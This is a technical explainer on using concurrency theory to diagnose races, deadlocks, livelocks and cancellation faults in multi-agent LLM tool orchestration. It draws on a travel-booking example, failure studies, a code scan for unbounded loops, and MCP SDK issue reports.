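# Concurrency theory applied to failures in multi-agent tool orchestration

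## Agents, tool calls and the basic ideas of concurrency theory

Concurrency theory is the branch of computer science that studies systems in which several processes run at the same time and affect one another, either by exchanging messages or by reading and changing shared data. It developed around operating systems, databases and communication protocols, where engineers found that parts that work correctly alone can fail in combination. Developers now build similar systems from language models, with several AI agents working in parallel on one job, calling outside tools and using shared files or records. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions one product that coordinates up to a hundred agents on a single job. Such systems can fail in the same ways as other concurrent programs. Two agents may wait for each other forever, one may overwrite the other's work, or a payment may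 go out before the approval it depended on.

### Agents, tools and protocols

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a "brain" (the model and its memory), a perception part that converts inputs into a form the model can process, and an action part that produces text or operates external software.

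A tool call is a structured request by an agent to run an outside function, such as a search, a database write or a payment. The model generates the tool's name and arguments, ordinary software runs the function, and the result goes into the agent's context, the accumulated text from which the model generates its next step. An agent can observe or change things outside its context only through tool calls, as Lyu and colleagues point out, so they are the natural steps to study.

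Orchestration is the software and rules that decide which agent acts, which tools it uses, and where the results go. The orchestrator may be ordinary code with a fixed plan, or a lead agent that hands out subtasks and collects the answers. Yan and colleagues call the layered arrangement with a lead agent hierarchical.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An application that runs a model connects to servers, the programs that offer the tools, and exchanges messages in a common format. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project published a sample request with its July release, in which a client calls a tool named "search" with one argument, the query "otters". Since that release, each request is self-contained, so an application that needs memory between calls has to pass an explicit handle from one to the next.

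The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for agents that delegate tasks to other agents. Each agent publishes a card, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes as a structured account of what the agent can do and how to reach it. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that the other agent is opaque: the caller gets its card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not its tools, memory, model or plan.

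### The gap between reading and writing

Language models are slow compared with the tools they call. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put a model's generation step at seconds to minutes and a tool's execution at milliseconds. An agent typically reads something, generates for a while, and then writes. While it generates, other agents can change what it read, perhaps several times. The old value stays in the agent's context, and the agent keeps relying on it until something prompts it to read again.

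Suppose other agents change a record at random moments, once a minute on average. If a conventional program takes 20 milliseconds between reading the record and writing to it, the chance that another agent changes the record in between is about 1 in 3,000. If an LLM agent spends 20 seconds generating output between the read and the write, the chance is about 28%.

Lyu and colleagues measured a case on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system for running and updating server programs. A repair agent had to find and fix every service running a faulty version, while a release agent had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services, called geo. The repair agent listed the affected services. At 4.5 seconds the release agent read geo's version, which was still the faulty one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the trial copy from it. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent fixed the three services on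 its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy kept the faulty version and was ready to take live traffic at the next release. Neither agent had reasoned wrongly, and the copy would have ended up on the good version if either had finished before the other began.

The two agents in that run never wrote to the same object, so dividing the writes between them would not have helped. Yang and colleagues limit their warning to systems in which agents read or change shared data during long generation steps, and they expect less trouble where the agents' inputs do not overlap. Judging by the cluster run, there must be no overlap between what one agent reads and what the other writes.

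### The travel example

For example, a travel-booking system might have three agents. A lead agent receives a traveller's request and starts a flight agent and a hotel agent. Both read and update the same trip record, which holds the date and destination. Both pay through the same payment tool, which serves one agent at a time. The lead agent waits for their results and reports them to the traveller.

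Khan (2026) constructed the core of the example in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, using a travel workflow from earlier research rather than a real incident. The flight agent reads "14 June" from the trip record and spends several seconds generating a reservation request. Meanwhile, the traveller uses another agent to move the trip to 21 June. The flight agent then submits its request for 14 June. The booking contradicts the trip record even though every component has worked as designed.

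### States, steps and what can go wrong

The methods for finding such faults share a mathematical model, the transition system. It consists of a set *S* of states, a subset of *S* that contains the initial states, a set *L* of labels, and a set of triples (*s*, *a*, *s′*), each of which means that the step labelled *a* can lead from state *s* to state *s′*. A state of the travel system lists the date in the trip record, the agent (if any) that is using the payment tool, what each agent has read, and how far each agent has got. If the record holds 14 June and no agent has started, the step "flight agent reads the record" changes two details of the state: the flight agent now has its own copy of the date, and its next step is to generate.

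An interleaving is one possible order of the steps of several concurrent processes. Each agent's steps keep their order, but the steps of different agents can mix freely unless something makes one agent wait for another. A run of the system is a path through the transition system, and a state is reachable if some path from an initial state leads to it.

A race is a fault that occurs under some orderings of concurrent steps but not others. The booking for the wrong date is a race because the flight agent would have booked the correct date, 21 June, if the date had changed before the agent read the record.

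A deadlock is a state in which work remains unfinished but no process can take a step. Suppose the trip record, like the payment tool, can be used by only one agent at a time. The flight agent holds the record and waits for the payment tool, while the hotel agent holds the payment tool and waits for the record. Neither can continue, and the lead agent waits for both. A finished system also has no next step, so a model must distinguish completion from deadlock.

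In a livelock, the processes keep taking steps but the task never advances. For example, if both booking agents release everything they hold and start again after waiting ten seconds, they may restart at the same time and collide again, possibly indefinitely. From outside, a livelock can look like productive work because the agents keep sending messages, calling tools and running up charges for model use.

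### How many orders there are

For *n* agents that take *k* steps each, with nothing to make one wait for another, the number of interleavings is

(*nk*)! / (*k*!)^*n*

If *n* agents take *k* steps each, the *nk* steps could run in (*nk*)! orders if there were no constraints. But each agent's steps must run in a fixed order, so we divide by *k*! for each agent, which leaves (*nk*)!/(*k*!)ⁿ interleavings. Two agents that each read, generate and write have 6!/(3!)² = 720/36 = 20 interleavings. Three agents with four steps each have 12!/(4!)³ = 34,650. Three agents with ten steps each, a short job by current standards, have about 5.6 trillion.

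Two agents with three steps each are enough to produce the wrong booking. The flight agent reads, generates and books, while the traveller's agent reads, generates and writes the new date. The fault occurs when the traveller's agent writes the new date after the flight agent reads and before it books, which happens in 9 of the 20 ways the two agents' steps can interleave. How often each order occurs depends on how long the steps take and when the agents start, so the orders are not equally likely and 9/20 is not the probability of the fault.

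Ordinary tests miss most interleavings, partly because each run follows only one. At a minute per run, trying all 34,650 orders once would take 24 days, even if the tester could force each order, which normal test tools do not allow. Timing in a test environment also tends to favour the same few orders. To save money and get repeatable results, many developers replace the model with a stand-in that returns a fixed answer at once, but this removes the delay during which the date would have changed. When tests use the real model, its random sampling and variation in the tools' behaviour make runs hard to reproduce, as *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes, and make failures hard to trace to one component. A tester who sees the wrong date once may not see it again in fifty more runs.

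### Safety and liveness

Before anyone can check all the orders, somebody has to state what should hold in them. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided such statements into safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. Lamport explained in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that he had to generalise two older questions about single programs, whether a program that stops has produced a correct result and whether it stops at all, because few concurrent algorithms are meant to stop.

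The exact definitions use runs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. If the program ends, the run repeats its last state forever.

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that lies in *P*.

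In the travel system, "the payment tool never charges the same booking twice" is a safety property. If the tool makes a second charge, the log up to that point is enough to prove the violation, and nothing that happens later can change that. "The lead agent eventually receives both results" is a liveness property. A log that ends with the lead agent still waiting doesn't prove a violation, because the missing results might have arrived later. Engineers often avoid this problem by adding a deadline. "Both results arrive within five minutes" is a safety property, so a log can show that it was violated.

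Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the flight agent books exactly once" combines "at most once" (safety) and "at least once" (liveness). Checking one doesn't verify the other, since an agent that never books anything satisfies "at most once" but not "at least once".

Freedom from deadlock is a safety property because the bad event is reaching a stuck state, which a finite run can show. This surprises some readers, since a deadlocked system looks like one in which something good has failed to happen. In a livelock, every state may be harmless. The fault is that the run continues forever without producing the result, so no finite part of the run can show it.

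### Process calculi, session types and model checking

A process calculus is an algebraic language for processes that run in parallel and exchange messages, with exact rules for each step. Robin Milner published the Calculus of Communicating Systems in 1980, shortly after Tony Hoare proposed a related language, Communicating Sequential Processes. The user describes each agent and tool as a small process and joins them with an operator for parallel composition. The rules then determine every step the combined system can take. A calculus also defines precisely when one part can replace another, such as a new payment tool for the old one. The usual test is bisimulation, a relation under which two processes can match each other's steps indefinitely.

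A session type states which messages a channel may carry and in what order. For example, the lead agent sends a task, the hotel agent answers with either a booking or a refusal, and the conversation ends. A type checker can often determine, before a participant's program runs, whether it keeps to the agreed exchange. Kohei Honda introduced the idea for two parties in 1993 and developed it with Vasco Vasconcelos and Makoto Kubo; in 2008 Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone extended it to any number of parties. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) contrast process calculi, where one composes local processes to obtain the global behaviour, with multiparty session types, where one writes the global exchange first and derives each participant's part from it.

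A model checker explores every reachable state of a finite model to determine whether any run violates a given property. If one does, the checker reports that run as a counterexample. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently invented model checking in the early 1980s. Lamport later designed TLA+, a mathematical language for describing transition systems, and colleagues of his built a model checker for it called TLC.

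Exploring states takes far less computation than replaying interleavings, because many interleavings pass through the same states. Three agents of four steps each have 34,650 interleavings but only 5³ = 125 states, if a state records only how far each agent has got. The number multiplies quickly once states also include the date the record holds and the values each agent has read. *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, a 2002 report by Lamport, Matthews and colleagues on hardware projects, describes a processor design for which the largest instance they could feasibly check had three processors, one cache line and two data values. That instance had about 12 million reachable states. The engineers found about 70 errors in the specification, about 90% of them with the model checker TLC. In an earlier project, however, the simplest run that showed a genuine bug needed four processors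 and more than 15 messages. The team found the bug by writing a proof, and judged an instance of that size too large to check exhaustively. The same limit applies to agents, since a model with three agents will not show a fault that needs four.

### Separating coordination from model output

None of these methods can predict what a language model will generate, so they usually treat its output as an unpredictable choice and check the coordination around it. In the transition system, the flight agent's generation step has three possible outcomes: the agent requests a booking, asks the lead agent a question, or gives up. The checker follows all of them from every state in which they can occur. If it finds no violation of a safety property, the property holds whatever the model generates, provided that the software around the model maps every possible output to one of the listed outcomes. Malformed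 output therefore needs its own outcome. Each tradition already had a way to express this kind of choice. Process calculi have a choice operator, session types let one participant select a branch of the conversation, and a TLA+ description can allow several next steps from the same state.

Bollig and colleagues build the separation into a programming language for agent workflows. The language makes the messages between agents explicit and treats model calls, tool calls and human decisions as opaque functions, with only their input and output types known. The researchers used computer-checked proofs to show that programs in this language are free from deadlock. They state that the guarantee does not cover whether the model's outputs are correct, the tools return correct results or the task as a whole succeeds. In the travel system, a method of this kind can prove that the hotel agent never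 pays before the traveller approves, but not that the hotel is in the right city.

Allowing every outcome affects safety and liveness checks differently. The checker also considers runs that a real language model would hardly ever produce, such as one in which a flight agent gives up at every attempt. In a safety check, the worst result is a false alarm. A liveness check can become useless, because an agent that is free to choose "search again" may choose it forever and never return a result. Whoever builds the formal model has to add an assumption that the agent eventually makes some other choice. For a conventional process, such a fairness assumption usually rests on the scheduler, the part of the operating system that gives each process its turn, but for a language model it is a claim about behaviour that only observation or an enforced limit on attempts can support.

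Khan assumes that the same inputs always produce the same output, rather than treating the output as a free choice. Some production systems behave this way when they recover from a crash by replaying recorded steps. He concedes the main objection, that a real model might have generated the same request even if it had seen the new date, so a mismatch between the value an agent read and the current one does not prove that the mismatch changed the result. Lyu and colleagues depart further from the separation by making the model part of the coordination. Their system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent judges whether its plan still stands. The guarantee that the outcome matches some order of running the agents one at a time depends on that judgement. In 5% of trials with a low-cost model, a notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered.

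## Deciding whether a failure is a concurrency failure

In the travel example, the flight agent booked 14 June because the language model correctly copied that date from the trip record, which later changed to 21 June. Someone who investigates the wrong booking will probably start by comparing the booked date with the current record. Because the record no longer shows 14 June, the model appears to have made the date up. A developer who accepts that explanation may rewrite the prompt or switch to a stronger model, but neither change addresses the fault.

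To tell the two explanations apart, the developer needs events that many logs leave out. A full log of the booking might look like this:

| Time | Event | Date in the trip record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Flight agent reads the trip record | 14 June |
| 10:00:01 | Flight agent starts generating its request | 14 June |
| 10:00:09 | Traveller's agent writes the new date | 21 June |
| 10:00:18 | Flight agent books a flight for 14 June | 21 June |

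A log of only writes and bookings would contain the last two lines, and the booking would look like a hallucination, a statement with no basis in the model's input. The first line shows that the date had a basis in that input.

### A diagnostic procedure

The investigator first reconstructs the order of events. For each agent, these are every read and the value it returned, the start and end of each generation step, and when the agent requested each tool call, when the tool ran and when the result arrived. Clocks on different machines can disagree by more than the gap between two events, so timestamps alone may give the wrong order. Whatever the clocks show, each agent's steps happen in sequence, and a message is sent before it is received. If these rules don't determine the order of two steps, the investigator should consider both orders.

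Evidence of which processes were waiting on each other disappears quickly. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) followed a coding agent as it diagnosed eight database incidents in a live system that sends marketing messages. Five of the incidents depended on concurrency, and the agent's first diagnosis was wrong in all five. In one deadlock, the application's log truncated the error report, so the agent could see only one of the waiting processes in the cycle. The complete report was in the database server's own log, which the agent could not open. The agent could read all of the source code, but source code can't show which of the possible interleavings took place. This result may not carry over to other teams, because all eight incidents came from one system and Pinto, who took part in the work, classified them alone.

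After putting the events in order, the investigator asks whether the same steps would have succeeded in a different order. For the wrong booking they would have, so the fault is a race. If the hotel agent had instead mistaken a price in yen for one in dollars, it could have made that mistake whatever the order of the steps, and concurrency would not be the cause.

A tester can check whether a failure is a concurrency failure by replaying the run with its steps in a different order. But changing the order changes what an agent reads, so the model has to generate again and may produce something different by chance. The tester therefore needs several replays of each order. If the original order fails in 18 of 20 replays and the new one in 1 of 20, the order matters. If both fail in 6 of 20, random variation in the model's output is a better explanation. Researchers already use replay to find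 the step at which a run went wrong. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) mentions AgenTracer, a model trained partly on runs in which its developers had altered steps and replayed the rest. To diagnose a race, the tester has to vary the order of the steps as well as their content.

Answering the question also requires agreement on what counts as success, which is easier to reach for a travel date than for a report that several agents write together. Early drafts of *S-Bus* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating agents' access to shared text, defined a race by whether the final text lay outside every valid path to the goal. Reviewers called this circular because there was no agreed test for a valid path. The final definition depends only on the pattern of reads and writes, and a separate experiment measures whether the resulting text is coherent. An investigator can likewise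 record whether the agents' accesses conflicted and, separately, whether the conflict did any harm.

The next step is to find the shared resource or the missing message. For a race, the investigator looks for an object that two processes both wrote, or that one process changed after another had read it but before the other acted on what it read. Agents can share things that nobody designed as shared data, such as a working directory, a browser session or the list of available tools. Khan counts the tool list as shared state because it can change after an agent has read it. A race can also involve only one agent if its environment changes independently. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (2026) describes races in which an agent captures a snapshot of its environment, the environment changes, and the agent's chosen action no longer applies.

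To diagnose a hang, the investigator lists what each process is waiting for and follows the chain of waits. If the chain leads back to its start, the processes are deadlocked. If it ends at a process that is not waiting, that process has either failed to send a message or sent one that never arrived. If there is no conflicting access, deadlock or missing message, concurrency is an unlikely cause, even if the timing looks suspicious.

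Finally, the investigator rules out a reasoning error by checking what was in the agent's context when it generated the faulty step. Pinto called a wrong guess "evidence-consistent" if it agreed with everything the agent had seen, and a fabrication if evidence in the context contradicted it. The flight agent's date was evidence-consistent. If the agent had already read 21 June and still booked 14 June, it would have made a reasoning error, and reordering the steps would not reliably fix it.

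A failure can have both causes. Suppose the flight agent's instructions tell it to read the date again just before booking, and it doesn't. The wrong booking then involves both a race and a disobeyed instruction. Pinto found this kind of mixture in four of the five concurrency incidents, where the debugging agent both lacked evidence about the running system and made a reasoning error. In one, it added a retry to recover from a deadlock and wrongly assumed that undoing the failed attempt would leave earlier unsaved work intact.

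### What the empirical studies counted

Three studies that categorize failures give some idea of how often people identify concurrency as the cause. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines recorded runs of multi-agent systems and presents a classification called MAST. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu et al., 2026) classifies bug reports about AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, which are frameworks for building agents. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon et al., 2026) examines bugs in agents built with such frameworks.

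| Study | Material | Categories for ordering, waiting or shared state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Over 200 runs of seven systems | None of 14 failure modes names a race, deadlock or conflicting write | No figure |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5,669 bug reports | 1 of 22 root causes (concurrency); 1 of 7 symptoms (hang) | 5.7% and 1.7% of a sample of 1,000 |
| Islam and colleagues | 1,268 posts and code snippets | None of 11 bug types or 14 root causes; 2 of 14 effects (hang, endless loop) | Hang: 0.2% on Stack Overflow, 0.0% on GitHub; endless loop: 0.9% and 0.5% |

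To build MAST, annotators read more than 150 transcripts from five systems and grouped the problems. Transcripts in the full study averaged over 15,000 lines each. Three annotators then labelled the same runs independently and revised the definitions until they agreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is complete agreement, 0 is chance), rose from 0.24 to 0.88. OpenAI's o1 language model then labelled runs and reached 0.77 agreement with the experts. Specification problems made up 41.77% of the failures, misalignment between agents 36.94% and weak verification 21.30%.

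The MAST modes describe behaviour visible in a transcript, such as "ignored other agent's input", "loss of conversation history" and "step repetition". A concurrency fault could produce any of these, but so could a model that loses track of its task. Repetition in particular is weak evidence of a livelock. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to runs of an investigation agent. With Gemini-3-Flash, it found step repetition in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones.

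Researchers disagree about what the MAST figures imply. Yang and colleagues link the whole inter-agent misalignment category, 36.9% of failures, to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan argues that concurrency failures are largely absent from such classifications because current benchmarks do not make agents compete for shared state. Khan's reading fits the material better. MetaGPT works like an assembly line and ChatDev moves through the phases of a software project, so much of the work passes from one agent to the next with little running in parallel. The misalignment category also includes failures such as drifting away from the task, which can happen whatever order the steps run in. Settling the disagreement would require checking whether each failed run would have succeeded with its steps in a different order.

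Zhu and colleagues do have a category for concurrency. They collected all 15,822 issues that users filed on the five frameworks between January 2023 and March 2026. They kept the issues labelled as bugs, and five experts removed reports that were uninformative or did not describe a malfunction. For the percentages in the table, they drew 250 reports at random from each framework except MetaGPT, which had too few. About 57 of the 1,000 reports (5.7%) had concurrency as their main cause, and 17 (1.7%) had a hang as their main symptom. An earlier study found lower shares, 3.3% and 0.3%, in deep learning frameworks, the libraries used to build and train neural networks.

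The concurrency category covers event streams that arrive inconsistently or end too early, and developers' misunderstandings of how a framework runs steps in parallel. Three other causes involve failures to keep information consistent or pass it on: in stored memory, in context handed between agents, and in data shown in a web interface. Together they account for another 6.4%, but it is unclear from the category names how many of those faults depended on timing. The experts gave each report only one main cause and one main symptom. A race that produces a wrong result would fall under "incorrect functionality", which covers 76% of the sample.

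Islam and colleagues have no separate category for races, so a race would fall under a broader label. Their "logic bug" label includes missing guard conditions, and their root cause "incorrect flow" includes any faulty control logic. Because "incorrect flow" alone covers 34.4% of the GitHub bugs, the lack of a concurrency category doesn't show that there were no concurrency bugs. The 0.2% for hangs is about two of the 951 Stack Overflow posts.

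### Whether these methods could find rare interleavings

If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs has an 18% chance of appearing in 200 runs. The MAST dataset later grew to 1,642 runs, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which raises the chance to 81%. But a language model labelled those runs using the existing 14 modes, so it would still have labelled any race among them as some other failure.

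*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how many failed runs researchers need before rare kinds of failure appear. It drew random samples from 3,211 failed runs with 26 detailed labels. Samples of 50 runs contained 81% of the labels on average, samples of 200 contained 92%, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. A collection as large as the one in the original MAST study is therefore enough for the common failures but can miss some rare ones. A sample of any size would miss an interleaving that never occurs under a benchmark's usual timing.

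Bug reports draw on far more runs than a researcher can record, so they can include very rare interleavings. However, a user has to notice the fault, realise that it isn't an ordinary model mistake, and describe it clearly. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any error signal, and that language models used as judges may disagree about the cause of a failure. Both bug studies also excluded the reports that were hardest to analyse. Zhu and colleagues dropped those without diagnostic details, and Islam and colleagues dropped Stack Overflow posts with too little code. Either filter would probably have removed a hang that one user saw once and could not reproduce. The 5.7% is best read as the share of analysable reports in which somebody had already recognised concurrency as the main cause, not as an estimate of how often agents in use suffer from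 races.

### Searching code for endless loops

Searching source code can reveal a possible fault before it occurs. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 Python agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. Ordinary code checkers miss many of these loops because they aren't written as loops in the program's text. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file and specify in another that its result goes back to the agent, and the framework then creates the loop when the program runs.

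The scanner, IAL-Scan, first extracts loops, model and tool calls, changes to stored state, exits and limits from each project. It handles the conventions of eight frameworks, so it can add connections that those frameworks create. It then builds a directed graph from this information. The nodes are the controlling conditions, the costly calls, the updates that make stored data grow, and the functions or workflows that contain them. An edge from one node to another means that the first can lead to the second.

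The scanner then looks for strongly connected components, groups of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other. Each group is a possible loop, as is a single node with an edge back to itself. The scanner keeps a loop only if the program can actually enter it and if each round can trigger an agent action, make a costly call or add to stored data. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the loop. A cap on an inner agent's turns does not stop an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit either, because the model may never produce the required output.

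The scan produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model discarded those that looked harmless, leaving 74 reported findings. Two of the researchers reviewed the code for each and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The six false alarms had limits that the scanner did not recognise, such as a framework's default of three iterations. The researchers also checked alerts raised only by two other model-based methods and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. There may be more, since nobody reviewed all 6,549 projects by hand. Repeated scans gave the same 340 candidates, but the language model's filtering varied, and two further runs kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

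One confirmed case is in NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant project. The code gives the model its tools and calls it in a loop until it returns a tool call or usable text. After any other output, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. It doesn't limit the number of retries, the running time or the length of the conversation. If the model kept returning empty output, the loop would continue, and each call would cost more than the last because the conversation grows.

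The diagnostic procedure would not class this as a race, because a single agent is repeating itself and there is no second process whose steps could come earlier or later. The same is true of many of the 68 findings, which include 17 retry loops and 16 tool-call loops. Another 14 are conversations between agents with no limit on turns, the most likely place for a livelock in a multi-agent system. The scan excluded loops whose only fault is that the agents make no progress, because this is not visible in source code. It would therefore not report two agents that exchange polite refusals until they reach a limit of 500 turns. The 68 findings are also only possible faults, because the researchers confirmed them by reading code and did not observe a loop that failed to stop.

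### Cases from public issue trackers

In some bug reports for agent software, someone has worked out at least part of the order of events. The most serious example here is a fault in MCP's official TypeScript software kit, which the public vulnerability database OSV published as *CVE-2026-25536* on 4 February 2026. In versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, a developer could reuse one server instance for several clients. If one client sent a request through that instance while the server was still working on another client's request, the kit could deliver a result to the wrong client. An agent that receives another customer's data may build a fluent answer on it, and a reader who sees only the answer would assume that the model had hallucinated the details.

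OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists the fault under the standard category for race conditions. It is also a privilege leak, because a client receives information it was not authorized to see. Version 1.26.0 of the SDK fixed the fault with new checks. PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK* explains that these checks immediately raise an error where the SDK would previously have sent data to the wrong client.

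Missing messages caused several reported hangs. In the Python kit, a client could send a message nested too deeply for the server to parse. The server's reader passed the error to the application but sent no reply, so the client waited forever. Lopez proposed a fix in 2026 that returns a parsing error to the client, as the kit's HTTP connection already did. This failure doesn't depend on timing, because the client would wait forever whatever order the same steps ran in.

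A report on the Java kit describes a less certain case. According to cobach, a client called a user-search tool at 14:58 on 4 February 2026. The server logged receiving the request, but the handler function never ran. Other requests still worked, which rules out a deadlock of the whole server. The client gave up after about three and a half minutes, and a second attempt succeeded immediately. The log places the failure between receiving the request and starting the function. Because the failure is intermittent, it suggests a race, but the log does not show what the other step in the race was. Retrying was a workable remedy because the tool only searched for information. With a payment tool, the client would first have to find out whether the original request had gone through.

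Lost responses can create the same uncertainty. In *Stateless mode drops HTTP responses for long-running tool calls*, tony-nekola-silk described tool calls in the Python kit that took two to five minutes or longer. The client received an empty response immediately after the server started the tool. The tool kept running, but its result never reached the client. An agent that takes the empty response for a failure may call the tool again while the first call is still running. The fault occurred when two settings were both on, one that makes the server treat each request separately and one that returns results as plain JSON. Switching them off one at a time is a sensible test for anyone who sees the same symptom.

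A different problem in the same kit occurred when a client program closed its connection while requests were still pending. Some internal tasks remained stuck sending messages on a stream with no buffer, which makes a sender wait until the message is received. The library that manages the tasks repeatedly failed to cancel them, so the program used processor time without finishing. The fix proposed by akshan-main removes the cause by closing the streams first, which makes the blocked tasks stop with an error, and then cancelling the tasks. It also enlarges the buffer from zero messages to one, which only makes blocking less likely. The two Python reports, numbered 1886 and 1805 in the tracker, date from between mid-December 2025 and late January 2026, judging by their numbers and dated entries in the Model Context Protocol project's commit list.

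Anyone comparing a new failure with these reports should first check which version of the kit the server runs. Real Python's *Python News August 2026* (2026) notes that version 2.0 of the Python kit came out on 28 July 2026, the same day as the MCP release that made requests self-contained. A server running an older version may have faults that the current documentation no longer describes.

Conflicting updates are easier to diagnose when the framework rejects them. In LangGraph, a developer describes a workflow as a graph of steps that read and update a shared state. If two parallel steps both return a value for the same item, LangGraph stops with an error because it has no rule for choosing between them. LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE* advises developers to supply a reducer, a function that combines the values. A reducer can join two lists of search results, for example. For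 a travel date, a reducer that keeps the last value it processes would remove the error message, but it would also discard one agent's update and leave no record of it in the state. Parallel tool calls can also fail when no values conflict. In *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls*, a user reported that LangGraph sometimes stored the results in the wrong order, and OpenAI's API then rejected the conversation.

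## Reading MCP and A2A for rules about order, cancellation and state

A late or missing response may be a software fault, or the protocol may permit it. To tell which, an investigator has to know what orders of events the protocol allows. MCP's current revision is dated 28 July 2026, and A2A is at version 1.0. Both specifications state most of their ordering rules in English prose with capitalised keywords. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason, and MAY marks a free choice.

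The reader turns a rule into part of a transition system by identifying who acts, the state before the step, the event and the state afterwards. A MUST usually gives one transition, but a SHOULD or a MAY gives at least two, because a program that does something else still complies. For example, an MCP server SHOULD stop work on a cancelled request, so the model must include one transition where the server stops and another where it continues. A model with only the recommended transition leaves out faults that occur between two compliant programs.

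### Connection set-up and concurrent requests

Before July 2026, an MCP client had to complete a handshake before it could call a tool. Over HTTP, the server could then issue a session identifier that tied the client to one server instance (Model Context Protocol, release candidate announcement, 2026). A model of that version needs separate states before and after the handshake, and a tool call in the earlier state is an error. The project removed both the handshake and the sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities, so no set-up step has to come first.

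According to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, programs built with version 2 of the TypeScript SDK keep using the 2025 protocol unless the developer opts in to the new one. The old rules therefore still matter, and anyone building a model should check which revision the programs actually use.

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the base protocol requires every request to have an ID and every response to repeat the ID of its request. A sender must not reuse the ID of a request that is still waiting for a response. Because the client matches responses by ID, the results of two parallel calls can come back in either order. But IDs are unique only for each sender, so two clients can both have a request numbered 1 in progress. A server that tracks pending requests by ID alone could send a result to the wrong client, the same effect as the fault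 in the TypeScript kit.

Servers process each request independently, and a client may mix unrelated requests on one connection. A server can therefore process two requests in a different order from the one in which they were sent. If the traveller's agent sends "change the date to 21 June" and immediately afterwards "book the flight in the trip record", the server may make the booking first. The client can enforce the order by waiting for the first response before sending the second request.

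### The cancellation race

Only the client can cancel a tool call. In the "stdio" transport, where the server runs as a local program and exchanges messages through standard input and output, the client cancels by sending a notification with the request's ID. The server must not reply to notifications. If the notification arrives too late, the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) requires both parties to "handle these race conditions gracefully".

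Suppose the hotel agent's client calls the payment tool with request 7 and then tries to cancel. The rules give these transitions:

| Party | State | Event | Next state | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Waiting | Receives the result | Done | Normal response |
| Client | Waiting | Sends the cancellation | Cancelled | Allowed while it believes the request is in progress |
| Client | Cancelled | Receives the result | Cancelled | SHOULD ignore the result |
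| Server | Working | Charges the card | Charged | Normal processing |
| Server | Charged | Sends the result | Answered | Normal response |
| Server | Working | Receives the cancellation | Stopped | SHOULD stop and send no response |
| Server | Working | Receives the cancellation | Working | MAY ignore it if the request cannot be cancelled |
| Server | Charged | Receives the cancellation | Silent | SHOULD send no response |
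| Server | Charged | Receives the cancellation | Charged | MAY ignore it if processing is complete |
| Server | Answered | Receives the cancellation | Answered | MAY ignore it |

The client starts in Waiting and the server in Working. The two messages cross in this run:

1. The server charges the card.
2. The server sends the result of request 7.
3. The client has not yet received the result, and sends the cancellation.
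4. The server receives the cancellation and ignores it because it has finished.
5. The client receives the result and ignores it because it has cancelled.

Both programs followed the rules at every step. The traveller has paid for a room, and the client has recorded a cancelled request.

Other orders leave the client in the same state. If the cancellation arrives before the server charges the card, and the server stops, there is no payment. If it arrives after the charge but before the response, the server may send nothing. The client gets no response in either case, so it can't tell whether the payment happened. An agent that takes "cancelled" to mean "did not happen" may book another hotel and leave the traveller paying for both.

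A model checker would find this quickly, because the safety property "the client never cancels a request for which the server has charged the card" fails after two steps, the charge and the cancellation. Faster networks make the bad order rarer but don't remove it. The client should treat the outcome of a cancelled payment as unknown. If the payment tool accepts a booking reference as an argument, the client can look up that reference before retrying.

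Reusing the ID causes another fault. If the client gives 7 to a new request after the cancellation, the late result of the old request will look like the answer to the new one. The base protocol forbids this reuse because the client has not received a response to the original request. If the server never responds, 7 stays unavailable. The client can avoid the problem by taking its IDs from a counter that only goes up.

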